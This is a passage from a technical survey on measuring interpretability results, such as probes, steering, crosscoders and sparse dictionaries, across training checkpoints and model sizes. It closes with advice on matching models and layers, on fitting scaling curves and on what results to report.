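Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained one classifier on the final activation and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible answers, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 prompts that the finished model got wrong, the first classifier was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, and their prediction errors did not differ detectably. This gives no evidence that information disappears between the final activation and the scores. But each classifier had only 20 training examples per answer and did poorly, so the test could have missed a real loss of information.

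They also steered Pythia-1.4B away from its wrong answers, towards the correct answer in one version and towards the answer the probe predicted in the other.

| Step | Errors before steering | Corrected, steering towards the correct answer | Corrected, steering towards the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% |

Much of the late improvement in steering shown in the last column may come from a more accurate probe, because steering could already correct most errors by step 8,000 if it had the right target. In the 6.9B model, however, steering towards the correct answer fixed 46% of errors at step 8,000 and 87% at the end, so the response to steering also improved. The steered layer differed between checkpoints, which could account for some of the change at either size.

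#### The OLMo 2 results

The OLMo 2 results fit the Pythia pattern, but they are weaker evidence and do not confirm it independently. Probe accuracy rose during training in the 1B and 13B models and ended at 2.33 and 1.58 times the baseline. In the 7B model, it ended at 1.20 times the baseline with no clear trend, but the six checkpoints stop at 34 billion tokens, less than 1% of that model's training. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not release the code that produced these figures, so others cannot check how they built the prompts or chose the layers.

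A separate comparison covers the finished OLMo 2 7B model and its post-trained versions. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example responses, errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. A curve that stopped at the end of pretraining would not show these changes. Later stages of post-training changed both measures very little.

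### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Following SAE features through training is difficult because separate SAEs learn partly different dictionaries, even from the same activations. A crosscoder avoids the need to match them by learning one set of features for several checkpoints. It reads the activations that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and combines them into one list of feature values:

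feature values = f(encoder₁ × activation₁ + encoder₂ × activation₂ + … + constant)

Here f sets most of the values to zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared values:

reconstruction at checkpoint t = decoderₜ × feature values + constantₜ

A feature can have a different direction vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present, because training shrinks it towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help. But a long vector does not prove that the model has learned anything, since untrained networks also preserve information about the input.

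#### Features that appear and fade

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They found two main patterns. Some features were present from the start, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features for the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier than induction features, soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. When induction seems to emerge therefore depends on whether a researcher measures attention heads or features in the middle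 layer.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and concentrated on features that affect subject-verb agreement. They chose checkpoints at which accuracy or activations changed sharply. For Pythia-1B, the main comparison used checkpoints at about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, by their count. They estimated the effect of removing each feature at each checkpoint and calculated

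share of effect at one checkpoint = size of effect there / sum of sizes at all three

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early model relied more on particular words and word endings, and the later one more on grammatical classes. Features continued to change between the last two checkpoints, although accuracy on agreement had levelled off. Within one feature, a larger share means a larger effect, but the shares leave out the overall size of the effect, so they cannot show which of two features mattered more. Three checkpoints are also too few to show whether a feature appeared suddenly.

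#### Features that merge across languages

Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, many important features responded to only one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English. Later in training, important features more often responded to several languages. The researchers describe this as merging, but they infer it from which languages activate each feature and do not trace individual features combining.

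They also counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

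Bayazit and colleagues labelled features by hand, estimated effects from gradients, and examined only the middle layer, all of which could affect these results. They note that early features are especially hard to interpret. Some may seem to lack a clear meaning only because the labels suit the later model better.

#### Dictionaries fitted only to the final model

Training an SAE on the finished model and applying it to earlier checkpoints would take less compute. He and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M with an SAE trained on the readout's parameters instead of activations. It reconstructed the final readout well but failed on early ones. This is only indirect evidence about SAEs trained on activations, but the sharp turn in feature directions that Ge and colleagues found suggests they would also fail on early checkpoints.

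Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint solved the reconstruction problem but made features impossible to follow directly. These SAEs also used 11% to 14% of their entries for each token, while a shared dictionary of the same size used 1.9% to 3.5% and reconstructed the readout almost as well.

The features in a shared dictionary still depend on which checkpoints it is fitted to. When He and colleagues fitted one to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B starting at step 0, 24% of its features were strong early and then faded. When they started at step 256, the share was 0.02%. Removing the early steps from the first dictionary's curves left the share at about 25%, so the difference came from fitting the dictionary without those checkpoints. Comparisons between suites therefore need similar starting points, which is difficult because many suites have no public checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps.

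### How often a fact appears in the training data

A checkpoint's step number is also a poor guide to how often a particular fact has appeared in the training data so far. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this frequency predicts when factual relations become linear. The study covered 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

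For each relation, they looked for one linear rule that turns the activation of the subject into the final activation that produces the answer:

final activation ≈ W × subject activation + b

They estimated W and b from the model's behaviour near eight examples. They then used the rule to edit the subject's activation, for instance to make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. The score, which they call causality, is the share of edits that succeed. They refitted the rule at each of eight OLMo checkpoints with the same eight examples, including any the model answered wrongly, so changes in the score could not come from using different examples.

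They also counted how often the subject and the answer had appeared in the same training sequence by each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they could only count appearances in the same document across the full dataset. The table shows the average count per pair above which causality was typically over 0.9.

| Model | Joint appearances |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

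These thresholds apply to the average over a whole relation, not to each fact. In the OLMo models, they held at every checkpoint tested, so the number of joint appearances mattered more than the stage of training. If the pairs in a relation appear together on average once every 100 million tokens, OLMo-7B would reach its threshold after 100 billion tokens and OLMo-1B after 400 billion. At checkpoints between those points, the larger model would probably have a linear rule for the relation, while the smaller one might not.

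The first checkpoint came after 41 billion tokens, almost 14% of the number used to train Pythia. The results therefore do not show whether the same counts would be enough in the first few thousand steps, when feature directions and the readout are still changing quickly. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that three models are too few to establish that the threshold falls with model size.

Frequency had a correlation of 0.82 with causality in OLMo-7B, compared with 0.74 for the model's accuracy on the relation. Some relations did not fit the pattern. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%, and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. The model can evidently recall rare facts without a single linear rule that covers them. For foods and their countries of origin, causality at one point reached 65% while accuracy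 was 42%, so a linear rule can also form before the model answers reliably.

This evidence does not prove that repetition causes the linear rule, because common relations, such as those involving countries, may also be simpler or appear in more regular sentences. Testing this would require training models on data in which the same relation appears more or less often. Until then, researchers who find that one fact becomes linear later than another should check how often each had appeared in training before attributing the delay to difficulty.

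## Putting results from different sizes on a common scale

After measuring a feature at several model sizes and checkpoints, a researcher still has to choose which models, layers and tasks to compare, and in what units. These choices can affect the comparison more than model size does. In CausalGym, the probe's causal effect is almost three times as large in the 6.9B Pythia model as in the 14M model, but it is about the same in both relative to the effect of swapping the whole activation.

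### Matching the models

Pythia models of all sizes have processed the same text at a given step, so matching by step holds the data fixed. Suites with different batch sizes need matching by tokens instead. Van der Wal and colleagues found some support for matching by step: probe scores first rose at about the same steps in all five sizes they tested. Scores later declined in the smallest models, and earlier work attributes such declines to activations that are too narrow for the large output vocabulary. Models compared at step 5,000 are therefore in the same phase of learning, but a comparison at step 143,000 includes small models whose scores have already declined.

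Matching by loss tests whether two models that predict text equally well also represent a property in the same way. The larger model reaches the smaller one's final loss early in training, when its feature directions may still be changing. Loss also varies by chance, by up to about 4% between runs of the same design (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*). Loss per token also depends on the tokeniser, so loss per byte is fairer for matching models from different families.

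For interventions, task accuracy is often the most relevant quantity to match across models, because a method cannot find a mechanism that the model lacks. Two pairs of Pythia models have the same average accuracy on CausalGym. The 410M and 1B models both score 86%, with probe effects of 3.69 and 3.66. The 1.4B and 2.8B models both score 88%, with effects of 3.48 and 3.72. In both pairs, the larger model is at least twice the size of the smaller one, but the effect differs very little. But accuracy is a coarse match, because it measures only which word the model prefers and not how strongly.

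The prompt format can also matter. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak probe score with its default chat template than with two alternatives. Using identical text for every model may therefore put some at a disadvantage.

### Matching the layers

Researchers usually match layers between models of different depths by relative depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps to predict a deeper model's residual stream from a shallower one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

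A particular feature may not follow this general tendency. In the evaluation-awareness study, most models' best layers were in the early to middle part of the network, but Gemma-3-27B peaked at layer 3 and Qwen2.5-32B at layer 2. Probing every model at its halfway point would have missed both peaks. Peaks so close to the input may come from the wording of the prompts.

Reporting each model's best layer avoids this problem but favours deeper models. Suppose that all layers are equally good and that chance moves each layer's score independently by about 0.025, a typical amount for an AUROC based on 400 prompts. The best layer's score would be too high by 0.032 on average in a 6-layer model and by 0.053 in a 36-layer model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another removes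 this bias.

Averaging over layers removes this advantage. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) lends averaging some support, concluding that language models use most of their layers in similar ways, like an ensemble whose members' errors partly cancel. If the first and last layers are exceptions, though, they affect a small model's average more, because they make up a third of a 6-layer model and only 6% of a 32-layer one. An average also cannot distinguish a feature that is weak everywhere from one that is strong in a few layers. Plotting the score at every layer against relative depth shows the difference.

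### Using the full swap as a unit

A log odds-ratio grows as a model becomes more confident, even if the model's representation stays the same. One correction is to divide a method's effect by the effect of swapping in the other sentence's whole activation. This full swap transfers everything that distinguishes the two sentences at that layer and position, and its effect also grows with the model's confidence.

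Arora and colleagues measured the full swap on every task. The table divides each method's average effect by the full swap's. The last column divides the selectivity of DAS by the same number.

| Model | Full swap, effect | Probe, share | Difference-in-means, share | DAS, share | DAS selectivity, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.40 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| 31M | 2.44 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 2.39 | 1.13 |
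| 70M | 2.81 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 2.70 | 1.02 |
| 160M | 3.17 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 410M | 4.16 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 4.23 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| 1.4B | 4.11 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 2.33 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 4.38 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 2.03 | 0.59 |
| 6.9B | 4.20 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 2.37 | 0.59 |

Between 14M and 31M, the probe's raw effect nearly doubles, from 1.16 to 2.22, but its share of the full swap's effect rises only from 0.83 to 0.91. The share peaks at 160M and then declines. Some of the decline may come from the penalty on the probe's weights, which Arora and colleagues did not fully tune in the larger models. Difference-in-means has no such penalty, and its share stays between 0.69 and 0.77 at every size, although its raw effect roughly triples. Most of the growth in the two methods' raw effects therefore matches growth in the full swap's effect.

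The selectivity of DAS rises until 410M and then falls in raw units, but as a share of the full swap's effect it falls almost steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Up to 410M, raw selectivity grows proportionally less than the full swap's effect.

#### When DAS exceeds the full swap

A share far above 1 is a sign that the intervention pushes the activation to values that neither sentence would produce. A share only slightly above 1 is weaker evidence of this, because parts of the swapped activation may work against the change. Even the probe has a share of 1.11 on one agreement task in the 6.9B model.

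The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Tasks | Probe, 14M | Probe, 6.9B | DAS, 14M | DAS, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject (6) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| "Any" and "ever" (4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Garden paths and gross syntactic state (10) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Others (9) | 1.02 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

On tasks that depend on the subject's number, DAS has about the same effect as the full swap in both models, so its excess over the full swap comes entirely from other tasks. The probe's share is nearly constant across model sizes for number and for "any" and "ever". For garden paths and gross syntactic state, it is lower and falls as model size increases.

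The share of 14.6 is exaggerated because it comes from dividing by a small number. The 14M model can hardly do the tasks with "any" and "ever", so the full swap has an average effect of only 0.37 on them. Shares are useful only where the full swap clearly changes the output.

Equal shares can also correspond to very different changes in the odds, because the shares are ratios of logarithms. In the 14M model, the probe multiplies the odds by 3.2 and the full swap multiplies them by 4.1. In the 6.9B model, the factors are 31 and 67, although the probe's share is almost the same.

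The full swap is also not the largest change that the property could cause, because it replaces the activation at only one position and other positions may still carry the original information. To measure how completely an intervention reverses the model's preference, a researcher would instead divide the intervention's effect by the effect of changing the sentence itself.

### Tasks that small models fail

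Arora and colleagues mark the tasks on which a model's accuracy is below 60% but keep them in the averages. Keeping them means that every model's average covers the same tasks. Dropping them prevents a small model's inability to do a task from counting as a failure of the method. The choice has a large influence on the trend in the probe's raw effect:

- On all 29 tasks, the effect rises from 1.16 at 14M to 3.42 at 6.9B, a factor of 2.9.
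- On the tasks that each model passes (14 and 26 tasks), it rises from 1.75 to 3.71, a factor of 2.1.
- On the 14 tasks that the smaller model passes, it rises from 1.75 to 3.15, a factor of 1.8.

Dropping tasks separately for each model is the hardest option to interpret, because the averages then cover different tasks. Accuracy near the threshold can also fall and rise again as models get larger. On one garden-path task it is 63% at 14M, 53% at 31M and 73% at 70M, so the average would include the task at 14M and 70M but not at 31M.

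Using a fixed set of tasks that all the models pass avoids this, but it favours easy tasks. The 14 tasks above include all six that depend on the subject's number and none of the four with "any" or "ever". A researcher can report results on this set alongside the full set. The probe's effect as a share of the full swap's changes little on either set, from 0.79 to 0.76 on the 14 tasks and from 0.83 to 0.81 on all 29.

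### Scores with a ceiling

AUROC has the opposite problem from the log odds-ratio. It cannot exceed 1, so the same proportional reduction in probe error (1 minus AUROC) looks smaller as a probe gets better. Wu and Wei therefore plot the error on a log scale.

Under their law for the truth task in Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size multiplies the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.86. This raises AUROC from 0.850 to 0.871 between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and from 0.930 to 0.940 between 32 and 64 billion. The error falls by the same proportion both times, but the second gain in AUROC is about half as large, which could look like saturation.

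Log error is harder to interpret when some labels are wrong. If a random 3% of the labels in a balanced test set are flipped, even a perfect probe has an AUROC of only 0.97, so measured error levels off at 0.03 however good the representation becomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, warns that misestimating such a floor distorts the fitted exponent. Checking a sample of labels by hand gives a rough estimate of the floor.

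Differences between scores also have a ceiling. Wang and colleagues studied how parameters move between checkpoints and measured how much a predictor improved on a simple baseline. The gain was largest when the baseline was moderate, partly because a high baseline left little room for improvement.

Selectivity has the same limit when it is a difference between two accuracies. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, given the probes' accuracies on the control task, the highest possible selectivity was 28.8 points for the linear probe and 7.2 points for the probe with 1,000 hidden units. Their actual selectivities, 26.0 and 4.5 points, were 90% and 63% of those maximums. The linear probe is still better on this scale, but its relative advantage is much smaller. If accuracy on a control task rises with model size, raw selectivity may fall simply because its maximum falls.

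### How much data a trend needs

Fitting a curve requires more model sizes than the curve has adjustable constants. The exponential for steering in Llama 2 did not meet this condition. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws for loss, using data from 485 models, and concluded that five models is "a safe bet". They also found that a wider variety of sizes can help more than a few larger models. Fitting interpretability scores may require more sizes than this, because the scores depend on the measuring method as well as the model.

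One unusual model can distort a fit. Choshen and colleagues give Pythia-2.8B as an example of a larger model that can make predictions worse. Cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data, did not identify such models, but repeated training runs of the same size can. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This picked out only the two 410M runs whose loss had jumped during training.

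Repeated runs also give a threshold for judging differences between sizes. If a probe's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two runs of the same design will differ by more than about 4 points only 5% of the time.

Choshen and colleagues recommend leaving out the first 10 billion tokens when fitting curves over training. In some model families, including Pythia, this reduced prediction error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. The advice is suitable for predicting final loss but not for studying how features form, because in Pythia it would remove roughly the first 4,800 steps, when much of the linguistic information develops.

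#### Different curves through the same points

Even with enough sizes, several curves may fit almost equally well. Wu and Wei's law for the truth task is

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

A curve with a floor of 0.03, perhaps from wrong labels, could be

E(N) = 0.03 + 0.115 × N^(−0.327)

From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, these curves differ by less than 0.008, while the measured errors lie up to 0.012 from the first curve. Extrapolated to larger models, the first curve reaches half the 72B model's error at about 1.7 trillion parameters, but the second never falls that low.

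In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in scaling laws for loss. The standard fitting method starts from many initial guesses, improves each one and keeps the best result. For four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as that result. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

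Part of this disagreement came from imperfect fitting, but better fitting would not always remove it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose an algorithm that divides the possible constants into regions and discards those that cannot contain a near-best fit. The remaining regions give a range of predictions instead of a single one.

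Extrapolating a shorter distance is safer. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to small models predicted results across a tenfold increase in scale. But separate estimates of the error that remains at unlimited scale, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varied widely. Accurate predictions near the data are therefore weak evidence of where a curve will level off.

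#### Predicting before measuring

The best test of a trend is to predict a larger model's score before measuring it. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues for judging scaling laws by how well they extrapolate rather than how well they fit the points used to estimate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that researchers should examine the individual errors, since a consistent pattern could mean the curve has the wrong shape.

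Wu and Wei recorded their predictions before measuring each larger model. With three Qwen2.5 sizes in the fit, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 10 of 12 when the fit used six sizes. This is only weak evidence that extra sizes help, because the samples are small and the targets differ. The three-size fits predict errors for the 7B model, while the six-size fits predict errors for the 72B model, where errors are lower and a margin of 0.02 is therefore easier to meet.

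### What to report

The following items would let a reader check the main alternative explanations for a trend across sizes.

| Item to report | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Results matched by step and by loss or task accuracy | Treating a better-trained model as one that represents the property differently |
| Scores at every layer, with the best layer chosen on separate examples | A higher score that comes from having more layers to choose from |
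| Results on all tasks and on a fixed set that every model passes | A trend caused by tasks that small models cannot do |
| The effect of a full activation swap | Growth that comes from the model's confidence, or a direction that pushes activations too far |
| Log error for bounded scores, with an estimate of label noise | Apparent saturation caused by the score or the labels |
| Method settings tuned at each size | A method that suits one width better than another |
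| Variation between training runs | A chance difference, or a run that went wrong |
| A range of fitted curves and a prediction made before measuring | A curve that fits the known points but fails on the next model |
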